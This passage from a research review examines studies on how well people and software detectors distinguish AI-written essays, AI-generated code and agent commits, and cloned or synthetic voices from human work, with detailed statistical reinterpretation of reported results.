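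In the later experiments, the researchers tried to make the AI articles harder to recognise. In one, a model reworded GPT-4o's articles. In another, the articles came from o1-pro, a reasoning model that OpenAI released during the study. In the last, the researchers told o1-pro to avoid the signs the experts had said they looked for. The averages in the table come from the five experts' individual scores.

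| Articles written by | Average expert: hits | Average expert: false alarms | Majority vote: hits | Majority vote: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93% | 3% | 100% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94% | 10% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4o, reworded | 95% | 4% | 100% | 0% |
| o1-pro | 79% | 3% | 97% | 0% |
| o1-pro, disguised | 74% | 7% | 100% | 0% |

Rewording made almost no difference, but changing the model did, mainly because of one expert whose hit rate had been at least 87 per cent in each of the first three experiments. It fell to 17 per cent with o1-pro and to zero with the disguised articles. The expert mistook contractions and slang for signs of a human writer, as the Finnish judges did with ChatGPT 5.2.

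The majority vote concealed one expert's failure to catch any of the disguised articles, because the other four still caught most of them. Voting works well when judges make different mistakes. If five judges are each right 90 per cent of the time and err independently, their majority is right about 99 per cent of the time. But an essay normally has only one or two markers, so the individual scores are a better guide to what would happen in a school.

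The vote produced no false alarms in 150 human articles, but that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2 per cent, or 20 wrongful accusations for every 1,000 honest essays. Professional journalists wrote those articles, and students' essays might cause more false alarms or fewer.

### How far five experts can be trusted

Russell and colleagues found their first expert by chance, as the best of five judges with varied backgrounds. They then recruited four more people with a similar background, and all four did well on the same articles. Only these four results test the idea that using AI for writing makes someone a good judge, because the idea came from the first expert's result. Luck is unlikely to explain four successes out of four, but the share of such people who would succeed could still be as low as 40 per cent.

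Other studies found no benefit from using AI more often. In Waltzer and colleagues' study, teachers and students who had more experience with ChatGPT were no more accurate. The kind of experience may matter, because Russell and colleagues' non-experts included people who used language models for other purposes. People who edit AI drafts for a living repeatedly see and correct the same patterns, whereas people who ask a chatbot for recipes have little reason to notice its style. But Russell and colleagues' study had only nine judges, too few to separate this explanation from others, such as a general talent for close reading.

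Wang and colleagues' study is the closest to a replication. Its 19 judges, most of whom saw a human and an AI text side by side, averaged 87.6 per cent accuracy. On one set of Chinese questions and answers, five people scored between 99 and 100 per cent, so high accuracy was not limited to one gifted person. But the AI texts often had bullet points and other formatting that the human texts lacked, possibly because of how the researchers had collected the human ones. The judges may therefore have identified some texts by their layout rather than their writing.

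No published study seems to have repeated the experiment with practised human judges and models released in 2026. The experts' scores are for text from 2024 models, and the one judge who failed against o1-pro suggests that skill learnt on one generation of models may not carry over to the next. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues found in *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) that the newest AI models can recognise AI prose with almost no false alarms. AI prose therefore still has detectable signs, but this finding doesn't show whether people can still learn to see them.

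### Learning from feedback

Practice with feedback helps, at least in the short run. *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025) tested 254 Czech speakers, mostly young and university-educated, on 17 pairs of passages of about 100 words each. In each pair, one passage was the original continuation of a human text and the other was generated by GPT-4o from the text's first 500 words. Participants had to pick the human one. After each pair, the researchers told a randomly chosen group whether they were right.

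The group that received feedback was right 65.1 per cent of the time, compared with 55.4 per cent for the group without it. Feedback was assigned at random, so the difference is good evidence that it caused the improvement. Only the group with feedback improved as it went along. Repetition alone also had little effect in Kalashnikova and colleagues' study, where the learning effect was only 0.1 to 0.2 per cent.

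Feedback seems to have worked largely by correcting false beliefs. Many people assumed that the human passage would be easier to read. Without feedback, the odds of a right answer were nearly eight times as high when the human passage was the more readable one, compared with about three times as high with feedback. People without feedback were also wrong most often when they felt most certain, and more than half of the answers they gave with the highest confidence were wrong.

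Shi and colleagues' judges did not improve with feedback, but they had to recognise a different person in every round. Milička and colleagues' participants faced the same model throughout, and the study did not test whether they would recognise another model or remember what they had learnt a month later.

Even with feedback, these participants were far behind Russell and colleagues' experts, perhaps partly because they judged shorter texts. If an article gives ten times as much independent evidence as a 100-word passage, sensitivity should rise by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. That would raise the feedback group's d′ from 0.55 to about 1.7, roughly half the experts' 3.3. The experts also had months or years of practice, compared with 17 pairs for the feedback group, and GPT-4o had no human opening to imitate when it wrote the articles they judged.

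### What a good grade shows

If a student hands in GPT-4's answer and gets a first, the grade is evidence about GPT-4 but not about the student's knowledge of psychology. The secrecy at Reading made this evidence better in one respect, because markers who thought they were grading students could not mark the scripts down for being written by AI. The answers met the university's standard for those questions, whether or not the markers could have recognised them as AI.

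Exam results alone do not show that GPT-4 had the ability the exam was meant to test, because abilities that occur together in students may not occur together in a machine. GPT-4's training text probably included many discussions of standard undergraduate topics, so it might answer questions on those topics well and still do badly on new problems. The weak final-year results would fit this explanation, but three scripts are too few to establish it.

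A grade can also reward qualities that matter less than the ability in question. In Fleckenstein and colleagues' second study, experienced teachers rated essays from 1 to 7. Among good essays that they believed pupils had written, they rated ChatGPT's higher than real pupils' by about 1.8 points for language, 1.4 for structure and 1.1 for content. The AI's lead was largest for language. The exercise was partly meant to measure how well pupils wrote in English, a foreign language for them, but fluent English is unsurprising from a language model. In a psychology exam, polished writing might similarly hide thin reasoning or a nonexistent reference. Some markers at Reading reported references that they suspected were invented, but a busy marker may not check them all.

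Fleckenstein and colleagues recommend adding oral examinations to written work so teachers can find out whether students understand what they submitted. An oral examination, like the viva voce in Turing's example, would also reveal more about the AI. An examiner could change a detail of the experiment under discussion, ask what would follow, and check every source the answer cites.

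## Telling AI code from human code

Unlike an essay, a computer program can be run to see whether it works. It is often harder to tell whether a person or an AI wrote it. Only a few experiments have asked people to try, and participants did worst on short pieces of code without comments, the notes that programmers leave for human readers.

### Forty short functions

*Distinguishing LLM-generated from Human-written Code by Contrastive Learning* (Xu, Ni and colleagues, 2024) reports an April 2023 survey of 44 software developers with three to five years of experience. Twenty-one judged Python code and 23 judged Java code. Each saw 20 functions with all comments removed. Half came from public software projects, and GPT-3.5 wrote the other half from only a short description of what each function should do.

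The Python group was right 50 per cent of the time and the Java group 49.75 per cent. Overall, the developers said "AI" for 41.1 per cent of ChatGPT's functions and 41.6 per cent of the human ones:

d′ = z(41.1%) − z(41.6%) ≈ −0.01

The developers tended to answer "human", which helps explain why they missed 59 per cent of the AI functions. But that tendency can't explain why they suspected human code of being AI-written as often as they suspected AI code.

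The survey produced about 880 verdicts. If those were independent, they would rule out a true accuracy more than 5 percentage points from chance, which few of the chat studies could do. However, they cover only 40 functions, and a different 40 might have been easier to judge.

The developers mostly explained their verdicts by coding style or the function's logic, and a few relied on intuition. One thought ChatGPT used longer variable names than people do. In one pair from the researchers' collection, both functions rotate a point around the origin with almost identical trigonometry. The human named a result "newx" and wrote out the conversion from degrees to radians, while ChatGPT named it "rotated_x" and used a ready-made function for the conversion.

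Small differences like these carry information. Xu and colleagues trained a detector on hundreds of thousands of such pairs, and it identified ChatGPT's functions effectively. So the developers' failure was, in Zhao and colleagues' terms, at least partly one of readout. But the detector had far more training at this task than any developer, all of it on one model's answers to one prompt.

### Why code gives little away

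A simple task has few sensible solutions, so two competent authors may write nearly the same lines. Many projects also use formatting tools that standardize spacing and line breaks, which erases personal habits. Programmers often reuse code from documentation or other projects, so their code may not show their own style.

Comments leave an author much more freedom. AI code typically has more of them, as Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024) note in *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*. Xu and colleagues removed the comments, which ensured that the developers judged the code itself but probably also took away some of the best evidence of who wrote it. Their result may not apply to a reviewer who sees a whole file.

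### Teachers, markers and students

Instructors and teaching assistants at the University of British Columbia did better with complete answers to assignments from their own introductory courses. In *Student Mastery or AI Deception?*, Wang, Akins and colleagues (2023) collected ten survey responses on 32 solutions, 14 of them by ChatGPT 3.5. On average, the judges identified 69 per cent of the AI solutions and wrongly suspected 22 per cent of the students' solutions, which gives a d′ of about 1.3. The study reports an overall accuracy of 69 per cent, but those two rates imply about 74 per cent. If the lower accuracy is correct, d′ was nearer 1.

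These judges knew what the students had been taught. They noticed methods that the course had not yet covered, and they took spelling mistakes and inconsistent spacing as signs that a student had written the code. Their results ranged from poor to perfect, and the more experienced judges did better. Most found the work very time-consuming.

In *A comparison of Human, GPT-3.5, and GPT-4 Performance* (Yeadon, Testrow and Peach, 2024), three markers at Durham University distinguished AI work from student work with 85 per cent accuracy, but they were mostly judging what the code produced. They were given 100 physics submissions, each consisting of 14 graphs that students or AI had programmed. Students scored about 92 per cent on the assignments, while GPT-4 scored 81 per cent with carefully rewritten instructions and 72 per cent without. The markers could therefore have done well by attributing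 the better graphs to students. They also rated GPT-4's submissions as more human when the rewritten instructions had improved them, which is consistent with this explanation.

Neatness misled the students in *CodeWars*, a classroom study by Chaudhary, Colombo and colleagues. At Cardiff University, 18 students examined three programs, one each by a student, an expert and the AI model DeepSeek. Twelve thought a human had written DeepSeek's program, and four thought an AI had. Ten attributed the expert's tidy, secure program to an AI. At the University of Waikato, 14 students were most confident, correctly, that a human had written a badly formatted program, but more than half of them attributed another human-written program to an AI. Both tests used too few programs to give a useful estimate of how well students can identify AI code in general.

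All these judges saw code from since-replaced models, and no published study seems to have asked people to identify the work of 2026 coding agents. These agents can read a whole project, edit several files, run tests and correct their own mistakes. They may therefore follow a project's conventions more closely than GPT-3.5 could from a one-sentence description. They may also make larger changes, which would give a reader more evidence of who wrote the code.

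### Detectors on unfamiliar code

Software can detect weaker signs than people notice, but it may learn signs that hold only for its training examples. *AICD Bench* (Orel, Azizov and colleagues, 2026) contains two million pieces of code in nine programming languages, with the AI code coming from 77 models. In their main test, the researchers trained detectors on solutions to algorithm problems in Python, Java and C++, then tested them on other languages and on other kinds of program, such as research code and general software.

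The detectors' scores are macro F1, which accounts for missed items and false alarms in each class, then averages the two classes' scores. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scored 0.46 on the whole test set.

| Kind of program | Programming language | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Familiar | 0.63 |
| Familiar | New | 0.42 |
| New | Familiar | 0.20 |
| New | New | 0.21 |

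The detectors' performance fell far more on a new kind of program than on a new programming language. Orel and colleagues found that the detectors relied on the standard opening lines and templates of competition code, which are little help in judging whether a person or an AI wrote a web server.

Several of the simpler detectors scored exactly 0.18 overall, the score a program would get by giving every item the less common label. That label was probably "AI", since all the detectors labelled some of the same human code as AI, while at least one detector correctly labelled each piece of AI code. Orel and colleagues take this pattern as a sign that detectors recognise AI code well, but a detector that labels everything as AI would also produce it.

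Another test included code that a person had started and a model had completed or rewritten. The best detector recognised only 39 per cent of this code as mixed and labelled 58 per cent as entirely AI. A detector could therefore attribute a function entirely to AI when a programmer wrote it and asked a model to tidy it up.

### Coding agents in real projects

The newest evidence comes from *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026), which trained detectors to identify commits made by AI agents. A commit is a saved set of changes with a short message describing them. Agents such as Claude Code and GitHub Copilot often sign their commits, so the researchers used the signatures as labels, hid them from the detectors, and tested the detectors on projects they had not seen. The agents' commits dated from June 2025 to August 2026.

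Given one agent commit and one human commit, the best detector would rate the agent's as more suspicious 86 per cent of the time, which corresponds to a d′ of about 1.5. But agents wrote only 5.9 per cent of the commits. Out of 1,000 commits, the detector would flag about 88, and humans would have written 59 of those. It would also miss half of the agents' commits.

Most of the evidence was in the commit messages. In a typical project, Claude Code's messages had a median length of 73 words, compared with 10 for people's. When the detector was given only the code, its score fell from 86 per cent to 72. When the researchers also compared only commits of similar size from the same project, it fell to 53 per cent for Claude Code and 55 for Copilot, little better than guessing. A developer could therefore hide much of what the detector used by shortening the messages and splitting up large changes.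 A detector trained without any Claude Code commits scored 52 per cent on them, hardly better than chance, although one that relied mainly on length and size scored 70.

Some of the apparent false alarms may have been correct, because any commit without a recognised AI signature counted as human. *AgenTag* (2026) found explicit signs of AI authorship in 5 per cent of 6,618 supposedly human pull requests (proposed changes to a project).

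People in real projects face the same uncertainty. Horikawa and colleagues describe a pull request to an open-source media player that changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines. The maintainer, who decides which changes the project accepts, closed it as probably AI-generated, and more than 240 users endorsed the maintainer's comment. The contributor said that AI had only supplied autocompletion. The commits had no signature, and the public record doesn't show who was right.

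### Similar appearance, different faults

Code can differ in quality even when readers can't identify its author. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) compared human-written functions in Python and Java with versions by ChatGPT, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen-Coder. The models worked from descriptions of the human functions, much as in Xu and colleagues' study. The researchers used static analysis tools rather than asking people. These tools search code for suspicious patterns without running it.

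Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, extended the comparison to C and to 787,562 pairs of functions. These are the main differences:

| Feature | Human code | AI code |
|---|---|---|
| Size and branching | Longer, with more possible paths | About half as long, with half as many paths |
| Style | More varied | More repetitive |
| Typical defects | Problems of mature, complex software | Simple, repeated faults such as unused inputs |
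| Security in Python and Java | Fewer and less severe warnings | More warnings, and more severe ones |
| Security in C | More high-severity warnings | Fewer high-severity warnings |

The results for C rule out any general claim that AI code is less secure. C makes programmers manage the computer's memory themselves, and human code had more of the serious errors this can cause. In the 2025 comparison, the models also produced about 4,000 fewer defective Python samples than people did, but about 22,000 more defective Java samples.

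The comparison is uneven because each human function had to fit into a working project, whereas the model received only a description. Some of the AI code may be short because it leaves out necessary checks, but Cotroneo and colleagues did not run the functions to find out. A static analysis warning is also only a reason to look more closely, since the suspicious line may be harmless in context.

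The three models are no longer among the strongest. Improta and colleagues also tested the newer Claude Opus 4.8 on 600 tasks, and the tools reported defects in about two thirds of its answers and security problems in about one third. They chose these tasks because earlier code for them had many faults, so the rates for ordinary work are probably lower.

Studying AI code from real projects would avoid the artificial set-up, but researchers would first have to identify which code AI wrote. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, identified it with filtering rules and a language model. If such a method mostly finds code with a typical AI style, any comparison based on it will miss the AI code that looks most like human code.

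### Deciding whether to accept code

A reviewer who can't tell whether an AI wrote a change has learnt nothing about whether the change is safe. Knowing who wrote it would not show whether it is safe either, since both people and models write vulnerable code. Tests and careful reading provide more direct evidence, but both have limits.

METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) shows how much automated tests can miss. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers of open-source projects review 296 AI changes and 47 human ones without knowing which were which. The AI changes came from five models, the newest of them GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The projects had originally accepted all the human changes, but the maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of them this time. Even after adjusting for this strictness, METR found that the maintainers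 would have rejected about half of the AI changes that had passed the tests. Some had poor style, while others broke code elsewhere in the program or failed to fix the problem.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to the models, which had one attempt and no feedback, and the maintainers may have recognised some of the human changes. It still shows that reviewers can find faults in code without first deciding whether a human or a model wrote it.

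Careful readers can misjudge a program's security as well as its author. The Cardiff students rated programs from 1 (no errors) to 5 (many errors), and on average they rated DeepSeek's program slightly better (2.43) than the expert's (2.66). But DeepSeek's program did not lock accounts or handle failed logins, whereas the expert's was meant to be free of errors.

Knowing the author can still help if it makes people check more thoroughly. Tang and colleagues asked 28 people, most of them students, to find and repair faults in code by GitHub Copilot, and told a random half where the code came from. Those not told often failed to realise that an AI had written it, even though they had Copilot available during the task. The informed group did better but reported a heavier mental workload. They also used Copilot more, so greater suspicion may not fully explain their success. Every program contained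 faults, so the study can't show whether a warning would also lead people to reject sound code.

*Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that there is still little evidence on how reviewers' decisions to approve a change depend on who they think wrote it. If warning reviewers that code is AI-written does improve their checking, projects lose that benefit when AI code arrives unlabelled, and detectors can't reliably restore it. Horikawa and colleagues therefore recommend that coding agents record their authorship when they make a commit. This would help with honest contributors, but anyone hiding an agent's work could remove the record, so unsigned code needs the same checks as code signed by an agent.

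## Telling cloned and synthetic voices from real ones

Software can now read any text aloud in a voice that sounds like a particular person. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026) distinguishes three methods. Text-to-speech turns written words into speech. Voice conversion keeps the words of a recording but replaces the speaker's voice with someone else's. Voice cloning makes a text-to-speech system imitate one person, sometimes from only a few seconds of their speech.

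A listener may ask whether a voice is human and whether it belongs to the person it sounds like. The answers can differ, since an impersonator's voice is human but belongs to someone else, and a clone can sound perfectly human without sounding much like its target.

### Is it the same person?

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) tested the two questions separately in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*. They used a service from ElevenLabs to clone the voices of 220 Americans from only two recorded answers per person.

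In a test of identity, 304 people heard pairs of clips with different words and judged whether the same person was speaking. They weren't told that some voices might be artificial. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, the median listener said "same person" 83 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent for two real clips of one speaker and 11 per cent for real clips of two people with similar voices.

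*VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) ran a larger test with 1,290 listeners and recordings of 100 American public figures. The clones came from a different commercial system, Cartesia Sonic 3. Each listener heard a real recording followed by a second clip.

| Second clip | Judged to be the same person |
|---|---|
| Another part of the same recording | 91% |
| A different recording of the same person | 69% |
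| A clone of the same person | 59% |
| A clone of somebody else | 27% |
| A real recording of somebody else | 26% |

These clones seem less convincing than Barrington and colleagues' clones, but listeners also accepted fewer of the genuine recordings. They accepted a different person's voice 26 per cent of the time and a new recording of the right person 69 per cent of the time, and the rate for clones was about three quarters of the way from the lower figure to the higher one. The medians in the earlier study put its clones about four fifths of the way between the equivalent figures, so the two results are closer than they first appear.

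The gap between 91 and 69 per cent shows how much depends on the recording. Tang and Groh took their real clips from interviews and podcasts, where the microphone, the room and the speaker's mood all vary, while Barrington and colleagues' speakers recorded everything through the same website. In everyday life, a cold or a bad phone often makes people sound unlike themselves, so a slightly inaccurate clone may not arouse suspicion.

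Speaker-recognition software, which some banks use to check customers' identities, accepts clones more readily than people do. Tang and Groh tested 11 such programs and general speech models. When accepting a clone as its original counted as correct, the best four made errors on less than 2 per cent of real pairs and at most 4.6 per cent of pairs with a clone. Most listeners rejected 26 per cent of those clones. A bank that relies on such software therefore needs a separate check that the voice is human.

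People could imitate voices long before software could. *The Curious Case of Impersonators and Singers* (2023) tested whether listeners could tell twelve impersonators from the celebrities they imitated. Four impersonators fooled most listeners when they heard a single clip and had to say whether it was the celebrity. Two fooled most listeners when they heard a clip of each voice and had to say whether both were the same person. Only one fooled most listeners when they had to pick which of the two clips was the celebrity's. Listeners heard no cloned voices, so it is unclear whether software now does better than a good mimic.

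### Is it a human voice?

Barrington and colleagues played another 300 people one clip at a time and asked whether each was real or AI-generated. Half the clips were clones. Listeners recognised 60.8 per cent of the clones and wrongly suspected 32.6 per cent of the real voices, which gives a d′ of about 0.73. That corresponds to picking out the clone about 70 per cent of the time in a side-by-side test. Because the listeners leaned slightly towards answering "real", recognising a clone "only about 60 per cent of the time" understates how well they could tell the two apart.

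In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) found that clones could come much closer to passing as real. They ran three tests in October 2024, each with 50 British listeners and the same 40 real voices. One test added 40 generic voices, which ElevenLabs' software generated to match a description, such as a young British woman, without imitating anyone. Another added clones of the 40 real speakers. The third used all 120 voices. The d′ values below are calculated from the percentages.

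| Voices in the test | AI voices called human | Real voices called human | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real and generic | 41% | 81% | 1.11 |
| Real and cloned | 58% | 62% | 0.10 |
| All three: result for generic | 39% | 72% | 0.86 |
| All three: result for cloned | 70% | 72% | 0.06 |

Lavan and colleagues calculated d′ for each listener and averaged the results, getting 1.30 for the generic voices and 0.10 for the clones in the separate tests. In the combined test, they reported 2.93 for the generic voices and 0.13 for the clones. The 2.93 is almost certainly wrong, because listeners that sensitive would have been correct about nine times in ten.

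The evidence that listeners were guessing about clones is stronger than the evidence behind most such claims. In the separate test, the listeners' average d′ was plausibly between about −0.02 and 0.22, and even 0.22 corresponds to only 56 per cent correct in a side-by-side test.

The word "hyperrealistic" in the title comes from research on faces, in which people judged some AI-generated faces to be human more often than photographs of real people. GPT-4.5 had a similar advantage over people in text chats. Lavan and colleagues looked for the same effect in voices and did not find it. On a scale of realness from 0 to 100, the clones averaged 56.6 and the real voices 57.6. A few clones scored higher than the people they imitated, but the study used a single sentence for each voice.

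Only the cloned voices were indistinguishable from real ones. Listeners could often tell that the generic voices were artificial, but the press release from Queen Mary University of London had the headline "AI voices are now indistinguishable from real human voices".

Before anyone mentioned AI, however, listeners rated the generic voices slightly more trustworthy than the real ones (57.9 against 53.8 out of 100) and much more dominant (58.1 against 40.4). People may therefore trust a voice even if they would recognise it as artificial when asked.

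### Why two tests of similar clones disagreed

Both research teams used ElevenLabs' instant cloning, but the d′ was 0.73 in one study and close to zero in the other. Lavan and colleagues gave the software about four minutes of each person's speech, probably much more than Barrington and colleagues did. To compare ideal examples of both kinds of voice, they also removed breaths, clicks and background noise from every clip, and avoided stutters and hesitations. This took away some of the best evidence that a real voice was real. In Li and colleagues' study of spoken dialogue, a lack of breath sounds was one sign that a speaker was a machine.

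Barrington and colleagues left such sounds in. Six of the recordings were classified correctly by every listener who heard them. All six were real, five were unscripted, and they contained background noise, mouth clicks and "ums". But background noise was not a reliable sign in general, and the least accurate listeners mentioned breathing more often than the most accurate ones did.

Listeners also did better when the speaker was talking freely rather than reading aloud. In a small follow-up with 30 people, Barrington and colleagues found median accuracies of 77 per cent for unscripted clips and 57 per cent for scripted ones. The unscripted clips also tended to be longer, and the follow-up could not separate the effect of length from that of scripting.

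*Perception of Audio Deepfakes in Spanish and Japanese* (López-Jareño, Romero and colleagues, 2025) controlled length better, with clips of 6 to 12 seconds. Its 28 Spanish listeners recognised 71.1 per cent of cloned Spanish interviews and wrongly suspected 22.5 per cent of real ones, a d′ of 1.31. For Spanish audiobooks, the figures were 51.4 and 37.4 per cent, a d′ of only 0.36. Listeners always heard the interviews second, so practice may have helped a little, though nobody told them whether they were right. Overall accuracy was 65.8 per cent in Spanish but 55.2 per cent in Japanese, which almost none of the listeners spoke.

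People being interviewed pause and change pace as they think, and a cloning system working from a transcript must generate these variations itself. People do this less when reading aloud, so cloned voices are harder to tell from real ones in a test with scripted sentences.

Two other studies also reached different results. *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues, 2026) found that listeners classified voices significantly better than chance. *I Hear, Therefore I Trust* (Erscoi and Kinnunen, 2026) asked 47 people to mark the parts of a recording that they suspected were synthetic. They did worse than chance on fully synthetic speech, but they still rated real and synthetic speech differently on qualities such as expressiveness and clarity. Psychiatrists' ratings of PARRY had shown the same pattern.

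### Worse detection or less trust?

The largest listening study so far, *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026), compares results five years apart. Volunteers in an online game heard one clip at a time, classified it as real or fake, and then learned the correct answer. The researchers collected 35,532 judgements from 1,768 people on real speech and on fakes from 138 systems. In 2021, Müller and other colleagues had used the same game with 472 people and 13 older systems.

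| | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes recognised | 72.9% | 71.2% |
| Real clips recognised | 72.7% | 64.1% |
| d′ | 1.21 | 0.92 |
| c (negative means leaning towards "fake") | 0.00 | −0.10 |

Müller and Choong conclude that people are no worse at hearing the signs of a fake but have become more suspicious of all recordings. The d′ values calculated from their percentages don't support the first claim. If only suspicion had grown, players would have called more clips fake, whether real or not. With the sensitivity of 2021 and the false-alarm rate of 2026, they would have recognised about 80 per cent of the fakes instead of 71.

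Players therefore became worse at telling the two apart and also developed a slight bias towards answering "fake". Without that bias, a d′ of 0.92 would give an accuracy of about 68 per cent on real clips. So weaker detection accounts for about 5 percentage points of the 8.6-point fall, and the bias accounts for the rest.

Even this small lean may have come from the game rather than from a change in public attitudes. Müller and Choong designed the game to present a real clip half the time. But about 65 per cent of the judgements must have been of fakes, because overall accuracy was 68.7 per cent, with 71.2 per cent on fakes and 64.1 per cent on real clips. Their separate results for groups of systems imply the same share. Players who learned from the feedback that most clips were fake had good reason to answer "fake" when unsure.

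Better fakes can also make people doubt real recordings immediately. In the first two tests by Lavan and colleagues, listeners called the real voices human 81 per cent of the time when the fakes were generic voices, but only 62 per cent when they were clones. This 19-point drop is more than twice the one Müller and Choong found over five years, and a general loss of trust can't explain it because both tests ran on the same day. Listeners probably judged how human a voice sounded by comparing it with the others they heard.

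Several other things changed between 2021 and 2026. The new game took its real clips from three collections, including recordings made outside the studio, and some of these clips may be harder to recognise as real. The average player judged 20 clips, compared with 32 in 2021, and so had less practice. Practice seems to help, since accuracy was 67 per cent in the first five rounds and 71 per cent among people who had played more than fifteen, although better players may also have been more likely to continue.

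In both years, the game also presented a system less often if players had usually recognised it as fake, so a system detected 90 per cent of the time came up about a quarter as often as one detected 60 per cent of the time. This lowers the score on fakes compared with an even mix, and with 138 systems there were more hard-to-detect ones for the game to present often. The players were anonymous volunteers, and some may have taken part in both years.

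To find out whether the public has lost trust in recordings, researchers would have to play the same real and fake clips to similar groups of people several years apart. The existing result is better evidence that current fakes are harder to recognise.

The false alarms matter whatever causes them. Warned listeners mistook 33 per cent of real voices for fakes in Barrington and colleagues' study, 36 per cent in the 2026 game and 38 per cent in Lavan and colleagues' test with clones. People who have just heard a warning about fakes may be equally suspicious of a genuine recording in a news report or a trial. Müller and Choong therefore recommend that public campaigns teach people how to spot fakes but also not to be too sceptical. These figures don't measure everyday distrust, however, because every listener knew that some clips were fake.

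### Differences between systems

The average for all fakes in the 2026 game hides large differences between types of system. Each d′ value compares one type with all the real clips.

| Type of system | Fakes recognised | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial services, such as ElevenLabs | 61.3% | 0.65 |
| Language models that predict short units of sound | 65.9% | 0.77 |
| Older systems that convert a sequence of text into a sequence of sounds | 75.4% | 1.05 |
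| Flow-matching systems, which gradually turn random noise into speech | 76.8% | 1.09 |
| Fakes from ASVspoof 5, a contest for detection software | 85.9% | 1.44 |

The result for commercial services is close to the d′ of 0.73 that Barrington and colleagues found for one of them. Commercial systems are among the easiest for fraudsters to obtain, so the 71 per cent average overstates how often people would recognise the fakes they are likely to meet. But these groups mix systems of different ages and quality, so the results don't show that one technique is inherently more convincing than another.

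Müller and Choong ran their own detection software on the same clips. It was right 94.5 per cent of the time, compared with 95.5 per cent in 2021. Its accuracy exceeded 99 per cent on four of the ten families of systems but was 83.7 per cent on the language models and 84.7 per cent on diffusion systems, which also start from random noise. The abstract's statement that the software stayed above 94.5 per cent "across all conditions" is therefore wrong.

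The software may also do worse on fakes from unfamiliar systems. Müller and Choong trained it partly on public collections, and they acknowledge that such detectors often fail on new systems. Müller works for Resemble AI, which sells synthetic voices and had some of its products in the test.

If one phone call in a hundred were fake, only about 15 per cent of the software's alarms would be correct, even if it were 94.5 per cent accurate on both real and fake voices.

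### Listeners who know the speaker

Most of these listeners had never heard the speakers, so they could judge only whether a voice sounded human. Someone who knows the speaker can also compare the voice with their memory of how that person sounds. In text chats, knowing the person helped friends reject imitations that strangers found plausible.

The evidence that familiarity helps is weaker for voices. López-Jareño and colleagues asked listeners whether they knew each Spanish celebrity's voice. Accuracy was 76.7 per cent for familiar voices and 73.9 per cent for unfamiliar ones, and the difference was not significant. With 28 listeners and 20 Spanish interview clips, the study could easily have missed an advantage of several percentage points. They cite an earlier survey of 200 people that found a much larger difference, with accuracy of about 80 per cent for familiar voices and 50 per cent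 for unfamiliar ones.

Familiarity with a speaker may even mislead people. Hope McVean, a doctoral student, describes preliminary results from 120 listeners in an article for CREST, a British centre for security research. The listeners identified 63 per cent of AI clips of Donald Trump as AI, but about 73 per cent of those of Linus Sebastian, who has a smaller following. One listener decided that a clip must really be Trump because the speaker was an "idiot". So some people judged the clips by what the voice said, or by their feelings about the speaker, instead of by the sound.

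That comparison involves only two speakers, and one voice may be easier to clone than the other. McVean also doesn't report how often listeners mistook real clips for fakes. If listeners called nearly every Trump clip real, they would miss more fakes without being any worse at telling real clips from fake ones.

*Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (Gohsen, Libera and colleagues, 2026) reviews twelve listening studies. In one of them, the speaker was a professor whom the participants knew, and the participants recognised the clone only 37 per cent of the time. This is the most worrying result for familiar voices, but it concerns a single speaker, and a professor's voice is less familiar than a parent's.

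People seem to notice something different about clones of close friends. In *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices*, Rosi, Soopramanien and McGettigan (2025) recorded and cloned the voices of pairs of people who knew each other. Forty-seven of them rated clones and recordings of themselves and their friend, and 47 strangers rated the same clips. Those who knew the voices rated the clones' trustworthiness, attractiveness and competence lower than the recordings', or at most equal to them, while the strangers tended to prefer the clones. Rosi and colleagues suggest that cloning software moves people's accents and styles closer to a norm that listeners like.

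A change that sounds like an improvement to a stranger may therefore sound wrong to a friend. But the friend may find a clip slightly less trustworthy without realising that it is artificial. No study seems to have measured how often people can tell clones of close relatives' voices from genuine recordings of them. *You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025) used such clones in phone calls, but it had only seven pairs of participants and examined how they experienced the call.

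### From clips to phone calls

*Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) notes that most clip studies use short recordings of neutral or scripted sentences without any context. A suspicious phone call comes with a story, which may distract the listener or contain a mistake that gives the caller away.

A telephone line removes part of the sound. Lavan and McGettigan's *A model for person perception from familiar and unfamiliar voices* reports that filtering a recording generally makes familiar speakers harder to recognise, while longer recordings of famous people make them easier to identify. Filtering could also hide faults in a clone, in which case a poor line would make it harder to judge both whether a voice is human and whose it is.

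Participants in an experiment usually concentrate on the voice, but someone answering the phone may be distracted. Gohsen and colleagues tested the effect of distraction with clones of four newsreaders. Thirty people told the clones from real voices with 68 per cent accuracy when they only listened, and 66 per cent when they also had to watch for a "3" after a "1" in a stream of digits. The difference could easily be due to chance. The digit task was probably too easy to show whether distraction matters, because only 11 of the 30 found the combination harder than listening alone. Accuracy rose to 75 per cent when news footage replaced the digits, but the footage always came last, so the practice people had gained from 48 earlier clips may explain the rise.

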